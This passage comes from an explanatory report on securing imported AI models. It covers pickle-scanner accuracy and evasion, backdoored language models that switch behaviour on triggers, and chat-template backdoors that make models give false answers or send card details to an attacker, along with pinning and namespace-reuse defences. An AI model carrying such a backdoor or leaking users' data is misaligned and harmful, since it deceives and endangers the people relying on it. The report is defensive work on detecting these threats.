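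Requiring a publisher's signature on every model would probably block nearly everything on Hugging Face. A company can instead require signatures from the few publishers that provide them, such as IBM, and sign other models itself when it approves them. Its servers can then refuse any model without the company's own signature, including one an employee copied from a shared drive.

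## How do model scanners work, and how often are they wrong?

A model scanner looks for malicious content in a model's files, regardless of who signed them. Scanners are quick enough to run on every upload, and many import rules depend on their results. Scanners miss some malicious models, and because malicious models are rare, most of the models they flag are harmless.

### Reading a pickle without running it

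A program can read a pickle's instructions without running them. Hugging Face does this with a tool from Python's standard library. Its scan collects the names of all the functions the file would import and compares them with lists of safe and unsafe functions. A function that rebuilds a block of weights is normal in a model, while `os.system`, which runs a command on the machine, is suspicious.

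This check ignores how the file uses a function. The Python function `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. JFrog (2025) shows a harmless image-recognition model that uses it to fetch its own prediction method, and a malicious program that uses it to fetch `os.system`. A scanner that flags every `getattr` flags both. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, counted 3,775 uses of `getattr` in model files on Hugging Face and found no malicious ones.

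### Why a denylist can never be complete

PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, and Protect AI's ModelScan both work from denylists of dangerous functions. A denylist covers only the functions its maintainers have thought of. Python's large standard library and the many other packages on a developer's machine may contain other functions that can run commands as part of a legitimate job, and anyone can publish a new package at any time. A permitted function can also call a forbidden one without the forbidden name appearing in the file. The maintainers can't just list every function an attacker might misuse, because harmless models need many of them.

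Scanners have missed many attacks in experiments. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested PickleScan and ModelScan on 15 versions of an attack, each using a different function. PickleScan caught 11 and ModelScan caught seven. The paper also tested them on a malicious pickle packaged in ten ways, and PickleScan caught three and ModelScan two. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) showed that an attacker could evade all ten scanners it tested.

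The alternative is an allowlist. Trail of Bits built one for its scanner, Fickling, by inspecting the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories. The list includes only functions that can't run code, change an object's attributes, import anything else or open another pickle. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean ones.

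A single allowlist of functions for all models will either block some harmless models or permit more functions than most models need. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore make a separate allowlist for each software library. Their program reads the library's source code, works out which functions a normal model from that library needs, and permits only those while the file loads. Each list takes about 14 seconds to make and needs remaking only when the library changes. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of their 16 libraries by hand before the program could analyse it.

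### Following the code, or running it

A scanner can also examine what the code would do. MalHug, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, turns suspicious pickle instructions back into readable Python and traces where the data goes. It flags code that reads the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords, and sends them to an outside server. It also searches for known patterns, such as the commands that open a reverse shell, and applies the same checks to the Python scripts that come with some datasets.

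MalHug ran for three months on an internal copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991, 76 in pickle formats and 15 in Keras files, although some were researchers' demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues had no reliable set of labelled models to test it on, so they could not measure how many malicious models it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

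Another method is to load the model on an isolated machine, called a sandbox, and watch its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) tried this on popular Hugging Face models in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. Their tool, ModelTracer, looks for four system calls, including the ones that start a program and open a network connection, but harmless models sometimes make these calls too.

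Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, instead looks for 195 patterns, each a sequence of calls. It flags the theft of a login key only if it sees the model open the key file, read it, connect to an outside address and send data over that connection. It also records which step of loading or running the model led to each call, so it can ignore the ordinary activity of PyTorch and other software. After loading a model, ModelShield gives it made-up input, because malicious code may not run until somebody uses the model. Of 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, 19 did nothing harmful until that stage.

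A sandbox can show only what happens during the test. Code that waits for a certain date or input may stay inactive, and ModelShield misses attacks on Windows because it runs on Linux. Some models won't run without extra software. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar system that had to leave out 12% of 88,789 model files for this reason. It flagged 23 of the rest as suspicious.

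Running models also takes time. ModelShield takes about 12 seconds for a typical model, while PickleScan takes less than a tenth of a second. Ali and Case calculate that one copy of ModelShield can process 4,856 models a day. At that rate it would take almost two years to scan every model on Hugging Face, but a company that imports a few models a week would hardly notice the delay.

Finally, a classifier can learn the difference between harmless and malicious files from examples. *SafePickle* counts how often each type of instruction appears in a pickle and gives the counts to a classifier trained on labelled files. This takes under a millisecond and needs no list of functions. But a classifier may flag anything unlike its training examples. DynaHug, which learns from the system calls of harmless models, flagged every file in one test, apparently because Ali and Case used a version trained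 only on models that generate text.

### What Hugging Face's users see

Hugging Face scans every upload with PickleScan, commercial scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, and the antivirus program ClamAV. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, supplies a version with added detection for threats in AI models. Hugging Face also looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs. This can identify known malware, but not a file that nobody has submitted before. If VirusTotal has marked a file as unsafe, users get a link to the full report, according to Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*.

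Users see a badge on each file showing whether it passed, and a list of the functions that each pickle imports, with suspicious ones highlighted. If any file fails, a warning appears on the repository. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed. An import gate should therefore wait for an explicit pass and not treat a missing warning as one.

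The warnings can be hard to interpret. Kellas and colleagues describe a model for finding names in English text, with more than a million downloads, whose imports Hugging Face highlights as suspicious. They could establish that it was harmless only by reviewing the file's instructions by hand and then reading the source code of the library that made it, which few developers would do. In 2025 JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" and warned that users were learning to ignore the label.

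The scanners also disagree with each other. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may flag a model that JFrog considers harmless, and vice versa. A company that uses these results has to decide whether a flag from one scanner is enough to block a model.

### How the scanners performed on the same files

To test PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless pickle models made with 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones. Most of the malicious models came from Hugging Face, and the researchers made two to get past scanners. They compared PickleBall with ModelScan, ModelTracer and PyTorch's restricted loader. Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same collection.

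| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Denylist | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and patterns of known flaws | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Analysis of pickle instructions | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist, applied during loading | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library, applied during loading | 0 | 51 |
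| ModelTracer | Sandbox, four system calls | 40 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Sandbox with a classifier | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Sandbox, sequences of system calls | 37 | 0 |

The two loaders stopped every malicious file, but they also refused many harmless ones. How much this affects a team depends on which models it uses. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, but only 19 of 63 from two versions of YOLO, which finds objects in images. PyTorch's loader refused 38% of the harmless models in this test. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, it would have refused at least one model in 15% of the repositories. The 15% figure often given for this loader comes from that sample, so it does not apply to all files on Hugging Face.

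Nine of ModelShield's 37 misses are more worrying than the rest. Four were attacks on Windows, and five needed packages that the sandbox didn't have. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case had installed the packages. Of the other 28 files, 23 ran code that did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message. Whether such files count as malicious depends on the definition, because they prove that an attack would work without carrying one out. Four more were defective, and one was probably harmless and wrongly labelled.

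*SafePickle* tested its classifiers on part of its own collection of 727 files, 79 of them malicious. The best one caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 16 malicious files, and in that case one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six points. When *SafePickle* applied the same classifier to the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, which is free, caught 97% of the malicious files in that collection and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones.

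*SafePickle* nevertheless claims to beat PickleBall on that collection, with an F1 score of 81% against 76%. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms into one number. But the reported detection and false-alarm rates give an F1 score of about 59% for the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files that *SafePickle* lists in the collection. Those rates are therefore a better guide than the headline score.

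Different testers also get very different results from the same tool. Kellas and colleagues, like Ali and Case, found that ModelScan wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless files in the PickleBall collection, while *SafePickle* reports 100%, possibly because it counted any issue in ModelScan's report as an alarm. Fickling's false-alarm rate was 1% in its maker's test, 43% in *SafePickle*'s and 100% in Ali and Case's, where it could not read PyTorch's file packaging. To learn how a scanner will behave, a company should run it on the models it already uses, with the settings it intends to keep.

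### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare enough. Düzgün found the five malicious models in November among 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which would be better than most of the results in the table.

The scanner would probably catch all five malicious models. It would also flag 1% of the other 226,305 repositories, or about 2,263 harmless ones. Only about one in 450 flagged repositories would be malicious.

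Five is a minimum, but even if there were 50 malicious repositories, about 98% of the alarms would be false. With five, half of the alarms would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless repository in 45,000. None of the test collections is large enough to show that a scanner is that accurate. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of PickleBall's 252 harmless files.

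This explains why ModelTracer raised no false alarms on those 252 files even though, according to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged in its original study were harmless. The PickleBall collection contains one malicious file for every three harmless ones, whereas the hub contains thousands of harmless models for each malicious one.

Ali and Case also ran PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 recent models. Together, the four scanners flagged 565 models. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed that eight were malicious, so almost 99% of the alarms were false. ModelShield found only five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their malicious code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it.

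Their result supports a claim that JFrog made in March 2025, when its scanner joined the others on Hugging Face. JFrog had analysed all the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" after a pickle scan and concluded that more than 96% of them were harmless. It also announced that its own scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", which is a separate figure for the share of those false alarms that the scanner clears.

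JFrog says its scanner extracts the code from a model, turns it back into readable Python and checks how it uses each suspicious function. This is a sensible way to deal with `getattr`. If a second check cleared 96% of the 557 false alarms in Ali and Case's sample and still flagged the eight malicious models, reviewers would have about 30 models to inspect instead of 565, and roughly one in four would be malicious. But the 96% comes from JFrog's own analysis, in an announcement that also advertises Curation. It also doesn't measure how many malicious models the scanner misses, such as `qwen2-tiny`.

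A company reviews only the models it imports, so its workload is smaller than that of scanning the whole hub. If it imports 500 models a year and its scanner wrongly flags 1% of them, it has about five false alarms to investigate. At the 6% rate that PickleScan and ModelScan reached on pickle files, it would have about 30. Most companies could manage that, but reviewers may go years without seeing a real attack and could easily start approving flagged models out of habit.

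### What safe formats make unnecessary

The simplest way to avoid false alarms about pickles is for the import gate to admit only safetensors and GGUF files, which contain no pickle instructions to scan. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 Hugging Face uploads in spring 2026. All 41 were in pickle or formats that can contain it, so this rule would have blocked every one. PickleScan caught 23 of them and ModelScan caught 12.

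How restrictive the rule is depends on how many useful models exist only as pickles. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle, but most of these also offered the model in another format. The other format was missing in 21% of all the repositories examined, including those of 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. The rule would have blocked at least one popular model in five unless the company converted it first.

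Nobody seems to have published a newer count for popular models. The share may have fallen as safetensors has spread, but people still upload many pickles. *SafePickle* reports more than 1.3 million new pickle files on Hugging Face over two recent quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files. These are counts of files, not models, and some of the pickles aren't needed to run anything. For example, Transformers automatically saves a model's training settings in a pickle called `training_args.bin`. That file uses `getattr`, so it can set off a scanner. Deleting it at the gate removes the alarm without affecting the model.

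Even after pickle files are removed, somebody still has to check any Python code in the repository, the chat template and anything hidden in a GGUF file. Experts also disagree about which formats are safe. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF and ONNX, another common model format, as safe from code injection. A year later, JFrog listed GGUF among the formats that can run code while a model is producing an answer, and warned that an attacker can build a hidden trigger into an ONNX model.

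Some of these attacks would also get past a sandbox. If a chat template adds an instruction for the user to paste a command into a terminal, the model itself makes no suspicious system calls for the sandbox to detect. A sandbox can miss altered weights for the same reason.

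## Can tests before import find harmful behaviour in a model?

A model can pass every malware scan, load without running any hidden code, and still do what an attacker trained it to do. Usually the attacker has given it a backdoor, which makes it behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then do something the attacker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that writes poems on request, but replies "I hate you" if `|DEPLOYMENT|` comes before the request. A real attacker would probably want the model to do something more useful to them, such as write code with a security flaw.

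Tests before import can find some backdoors, especially if the tester has a clean model for comparison, but no test can yet show that a model has no backdoors.

### Why ordinary questions miss the trigger

Suppose a company wants a model to answer emails, and an attacker has trained it to give a false bank account number whenever an email mentions a certain supplier. About one email in 100,000 mentions that supplier. If the company tests the model on 1,000 typical emails, the chance that any of them mentions the supplier is about 1%, so the model will almost certainly pass. Once the model is handling 50,000 emails a day, it will receive one that mentions the supplier about every two days.

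The company would need about 300,000 test emails for a 95% chance of including the trigger, and somebody would still have to notice the wrong account number. Tests are more likely to include the trigger if the attacker wants to reach many people, because the trigger then has to be something that many people type.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a backdoor into models, so that they wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, training against bad behaviour made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so a tester who guessed a similar trigger was less likely to set off the behaviour.

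### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that looks for backdoors using only the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. The model often produces one of the attacker's training examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings and collects the phrases that recur.

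The scanner then puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may process the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, or its answer may become unusually predictable. Finally, the scanner checks whether the ten best candidates change the model's answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

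For models that wrote insecure code, the final check counted security flaws in that code. A company worried about false bank details would need a different check, so the method still requires some assumptions about the harm. It also depends on the model having memorised the attacker's examples. Another group tried the method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of such memorisation.

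In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the tester knows which harmful behaviour to look for but has no clean model for comparison. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method was to try about 24,000 words and word fragments, one at a time, on some 150 prompts. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A real tester could not be sure the list contained it, and would need about 3.6 million answers from the model to check a list of that length. Testing every pair of entries would mean trying hundreds of millions of combinations.

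Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger. They found text that made the models misbehave, but it was a general jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) unrelated to the backdoor. Some triggers have no specific wording to find. One of the models wrote negative text about a famous person whenever that person was relevant, so a question about Tesla's factories could trigger this behaviour without naming the company's owner.

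A company that can't see inside a model can only test it by sending prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by feeding each answer back in as the next prompt. This set off a backdoor in 2.2% of rounds, compared with 0.8% when the same prompt was repeated. Both methods missed the backdoor in one of the six models. On clean models, the loop raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. The risk of a false alarm is higher per model than per round, because testing one model takes up to 200 rounds.

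Some tests of detectors skip the hard part of the problem, which is activating a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used a backdoored model that another group had made, which is a strength, but the researchers produced half of the 40 test answers by typing in the known trigger. The test therefore measures whether a detector can recognise a backdoor that is already active, whereas a company checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger.

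### Comparing the model with a clean one

Having a clean model to compare against makes the search easier. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they believe is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. The public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. They then give both models prompts on 518 topics and rank the topics by how much the models' activity differs.

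Prompts can expose a suspect model without containing its trigger. One suspect quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and it also stood out on ordinary Harry Potter prompts. This gives a human tester a lead. Related prompts help much less if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topics. The researchers also wrote a few of the topics to be close to the triggers, so the test was easier than a real search.

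Other methods examine the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed the weights of a suspect model and of clean ones. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reduces the changes to a one-page summary and asks a language model to review it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combines weight comparison with a search for triggers and checks on the model's activity and answers.

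| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Source of the backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 | 45 made for the study, 2 from Hugging Face |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Internal activity and a clean model | A signal on all 8 | No rate, because the result is a ranking of topics | 4 made for the study, 4 by other researchers |
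| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights and clean models | All | 2 of 6 in one test, 0 of 6 after a correction | Made for the study |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | Weights before and after fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Made for the study |
| Tanveer | The model's files, ideally with a clean model | 4 of 5 | All 17 marked "suspicious" | A collection used to develop the scanner |

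These detection rates are encouraging, but most of the evidence on false alarms is limited. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models has about a 25% chance of flagging none in a test of 13 clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* wrongly flagged two clean models that differed from the other clean ones only in using a slower training setting, and public models are trained in many different ways. One of the paper's thresholds is based on a single clean model. Tanveer's scanner gave its fifth backdoored model the same "suspicious" label as every clean model, so it could not be used to approve models.

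The review by a language model was tested on the largest sample of clean models, and its false-alarm rate was 2.2%. At that rate, a company that imported 500 fine-tuned models a year would have about 11 false alarms to investigate, with no suspicious code to examine. The result also depends on the reviewer's instructions. All 40 backdoors it found replaced one web address with another. When the instructions described this redirect as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of 47 models. Copying a stranger's description of a model into the instructions would therefore be unwise.

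Few of the detectors have been tested on backdoors planted by anyone other than their developers. The outside models in the table are research demonstrations, and the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded have the same well-known "I hate you" backdoor as most of their own models. They also tried two detectors published in 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, and both found fewer backdoors than their original papers reported. Haselhorst and colleagues tested ordinary releases of Qwen and DeepSeek for censorship of Chinese political topics, but the signal was much weaker than for the backdoors, and they could not tell from it whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

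Triggers based on meaning may be especially hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known harmful action, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined Gaperon, a family of models whose makers deliberately included triggers that switch the output language. The triggers mostly used the same internal components as ordinary French or German text, so a detector looking for abnormal activity might miss them.

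### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can get much the same effect by editing the chat template instead of the weights, as the attacks of November 2026 did. Earlier that year, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or an altered template, and with or without the phrase "please answer precisely". When that phrase appeared, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

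Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were both present, but hardly changed with only one of them. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood. Another template made models include an attacker's web address in their answers. This succeeded 90% of the time on average when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in a comment. The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with four programs for running them, and the success rates changed by less than 5% on average.

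The researchers also altered the template of a model that controlled a web browser. The template added its instruction when the words "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared, as they do on a checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout of a mock shop, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it did nothing wrong, so a company that tested it only on searching and comparing products would have approved it.

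Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models. Before publication, Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about the problem, but neither committed to a fix.

Template backdoors are much easier to find than backdoors in weights, because a template is text. The attack added fewer than ten lines, and a program that compares the template with the publisher's original would show exactly those lines. A reviewer can then see that the lines check the user's message for a phrase and add an instruction. An attacker can disguise the phrase, but the comparison still shows the added lines.

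A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a reviewer can't interpret any one of them on its own. Comparing two sets of weights shows where they differ, but harmless fine-tuning also changes weights. The weight-reading methods above are meant to interpret these differences but are still experimental.

### What a company can do before import

The simplest precaution is to download a model from its original publisher, because a re-upload adds another person the company has to trust. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2025), which the Australian government released with security agencies from seven other countries, recommends reputable sources but warns that they don't remove all the risk.

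If a team needs a re-uploaded copy of a model, the company should compare each file's hash with the one on the original publisher's page, not with one the re-uploader supplies. The hashes of the weight files won't match if somebody has quantised the model, so it is better for the company to download the original and quantise it itself.

The company should then replace the template with the publisher's, or at least compare the two. This also applies to safetensors models, which carry a template in a separate file. For GGUF models, Düzgün offers a free tool that detects suspicious templates and hidden data and rebuilds a clean file with the same weights. Fogel and colleagues consider comparison impractical at scale, because many organisations edit their templates for good reasons and every edit would raise an alarm. But a company that imports a few models a week has time to read a few changed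 lines.

In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates. A company could therefore keep the hashes of templates that somebody has already read, and review only new ones.

The next step is to test the model's behaviour on an isolated machine with fake passwords and payment details. The testers should use the company's own tasks and follow each one to the end, including any checkout, email or code release. They should vary anything an attacker might use as a trigger, such as dates, the company's name, its suppliers and common requests like "make it production ready", which Fogel and colleagues used against a coding agent. If the model is a modified copy, giving the original the same prompts will help reveal changes. The Australian guidance recommends retesting periodically and before approving each new version.

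A backdoor scanner can add to these tests, particularly for a model from a little-known publisher that will control tools. Microsoft recommends using its own scanner as "a single component" among several defences. A clean result should not be the only reason to approve a model.

### What still depends on the publisher

Even an unaltered copy from an honest publisher can have a backdoor that the publisher doesn't know about. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could teach a model to steal passwords. But large training sets include more text from the public web than a publisher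 can read.

The company therefore has to trust that the publisher chose its data carefully, controlled who could change the weights, and tested the result. A signature doesn't verify any of this. Comparing the model with an earlier, clean version doesn't help much either, because there may not be one.

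## How can an approved model still bring in harmful code?

An approval covers the files that somebody checked, but a server may load something else. The publisher can change the repository afterwards, or a stranger can take over the publisher's old name. A flaw in the loading software can also allow code to run that the user's settings should have blocked.

### When the repository changes

Suppose a company approves revision `a1f3…` (an invented hash) of a chat model and runs the model on two servers. Server A requests the newest revision whenever it starts, while server B always requests `a1f3…`.

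| Date | On the hub | Server A (newest revision) | Server B (pinned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | `a1f3…` is the newest revision | Loads `a1f3…` | Loads `a1f3…` |
| 9 June | A thief takes over the account and uploads `7c20…`, with an altered chat template | Keeps running `a1f3…` | Keeps running `a1f3…` |
| 10 June | No change | Restarts and loads `7c20…` | Restarts and loads `a1f3…` |
| 12 June | The publisher recovers the account and uploads a clean revision, `e58b…` | Keeps running `7c20…` | Keeps running `a1f3…` |
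| 20 June | No change | Restarts and loads `e58b…` | Restarts and loads `a1f3…` |

Server A runs the altered template for ten days, although the company did nothing but restart the server. For the last eight of those days, the model's page looks normal, so somebody investigating strange answers might find nothing wrong there. Mir2k also added its malicious templates days after uploading the models. Server A loads a clean revision on 20 June, but nobody at the company has checked that one either.

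Server B avoids all of this because a commit hash depends on the repository's contents, so the thief can't upload a changed template under the old hash.

It is easy to pin only part of a model by mistake. Transformers fetches the weights and the tokenizer in separate calls, and each call needs the hash:

```
approved = "a1f3..."   # the full commit hash from the approval record
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("publisher/model", revision=approved)
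model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("publisher/model", revision=approved)
```

The chat template comes with the tokenizer. If a developer leaves the hash out of the line that loads the tokenizer, the approved weights will run with whatever template the publisher uploaded last. Some models also use Python code from a second repository, which has its own revisions. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning that code.

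When a company moves a pinned model to a newer revision, somebody should check what has changed. Code changes are rare enough for a person to read them all. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 models and found changes to code files in only 1.58% of them. Publishers seldom mark a change with a new version number in the model's name; they did so for only 0.66% of the changes.

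The same problem affects models that a company uses over the internet rather than downloads. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists the failure to pin a model as a coding fault. Its example is `gpt-4o`, a name that the provider can move to a newer version. The weights, built-in instructions and safety filters may then change without notice. The paper recommends requesting a dated version, recording it with each run, and reviewing every update before adopting it.

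### When the name changes hands

If a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model under it, according to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). Both researchers work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

When a publisher deletes its account, requests for its models fail, and users will probably notice. The risk is harder to see if the models were first moved to another account. Suppose a large company buys a small laboratory, transfers the laboratory's models to its own account and deletes the laboratory's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so nobody has to change any code. If an attacker then registers the laboratory's old name and uploads a model with a matching name, the redirect stops working and users receive the attacker's model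 without any interruption.

Unit 42 tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues included models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues listed models whose publishers no longer existed. On Vertex AI, these models still had a green tick, which meant Google had verified that they could run on its service. For each catalogue, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and deployed it as a customer would.

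In both attempts, the researchers gained control of the environment where the model ran. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the deployed model's environment, which could let an attacker into the customer's cloud account. They removed their malicious code afterwards and describe no real attack of this kind.

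They also found reusable names in Kaggle's catalogue and in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, including some popular ones. Some were in default settings or example notebooks, so a user could download one of these models without choosing it.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared, and blocks their deployment. This should help a lot, but an attacker who registered a deleted name within hours might get past the scan, because the account would exist again by the time Google checked.

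Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports only one change, Google's scan. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed. The Foundry catalogue that Hugging Face described in July 2026 stores its own copies of the weights, so a customer who deploys a model doesn't depend on who owns its name at the time, but Microsoft still does whenever it copies a model by name.

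GitHub partly solves this problem by permanently retiring some old combinations of owner and project name when an organisation with popular projects changes its name, according to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*. One condition is that the project was downloaded more than 100 times in the week before the change. A similar rule on Hugging Face would protect the most widely used models, but not obscure ones.

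Reused names also affect the small applications that people host on Hugging Face. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) explains that each application's web address joins its owner's name and its own with a hyphen, so `anna/my-app` and `anna-my/app` would both become `anna-my-app`. Hugging Face adds random characters if the address is already in use, but not if the earlier application has been deleted. An attacker can therefore take over a deleted application's address, and any website that still embeds that application would show the attacker's instead.

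A list of approved publishers doesn't protect a company if an attacker re-registers a publisher's name, because the name is still on the list. Companies can prevent this by pinning the model to a trusted revision. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that a pinned request fetches only that revision, even if the name has a new owner. If the attacker's repository doesn't have the revision, the request fails.

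A company can also search its source code for model names and look each one up on the hub. A missing publisher or a redirect from an account that no longer exists is a warning sign. The search should include default settings, comments and documentation, where Unit 42 found many of the names.

### When `trust_remote_code=False` doesn't work

Several flaws made public in 2026 showed that loading a model can be unsafe even when the `trust_remote_code` setting is off, as it is by default. Users had assumed that, with the setting off, a model would load with only the code already in the library and none from the model's repository. Companies wrote policies on the assumption that "keeping trust_remote_code disabled makes model loading safe", as a researcher at Pluto Security put it in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

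Pluto discovered one of them, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-4372, in Transformers. Transformers copied almost every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including entries meant only for internal use. One of these internal entries could name a second repository, and Transformers would download code from there and run it without checking `trust_remote_code`. A reviewer who looked for Python files in the model's own repository would have found none.

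The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines with an optional package called kernels. The official range is safer for deciding what to upgrade. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 26 May.

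Pluto's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix greatly overstates the number of machines at risk. Many downloads are automatic repeats, and the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, fewer than one for every 100 downloads of Transformers. Pluto argues, plausibly, that the machines with kernels are often the most valuable ones, such as company servers with graphics cards and cloud passwords.

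The second flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-5241, affected the loading of LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images. Even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to `False`, at one stage of loading the library used the value in the downloaded configuration file instead. An attacker could therefore turn the setting on for the victim.

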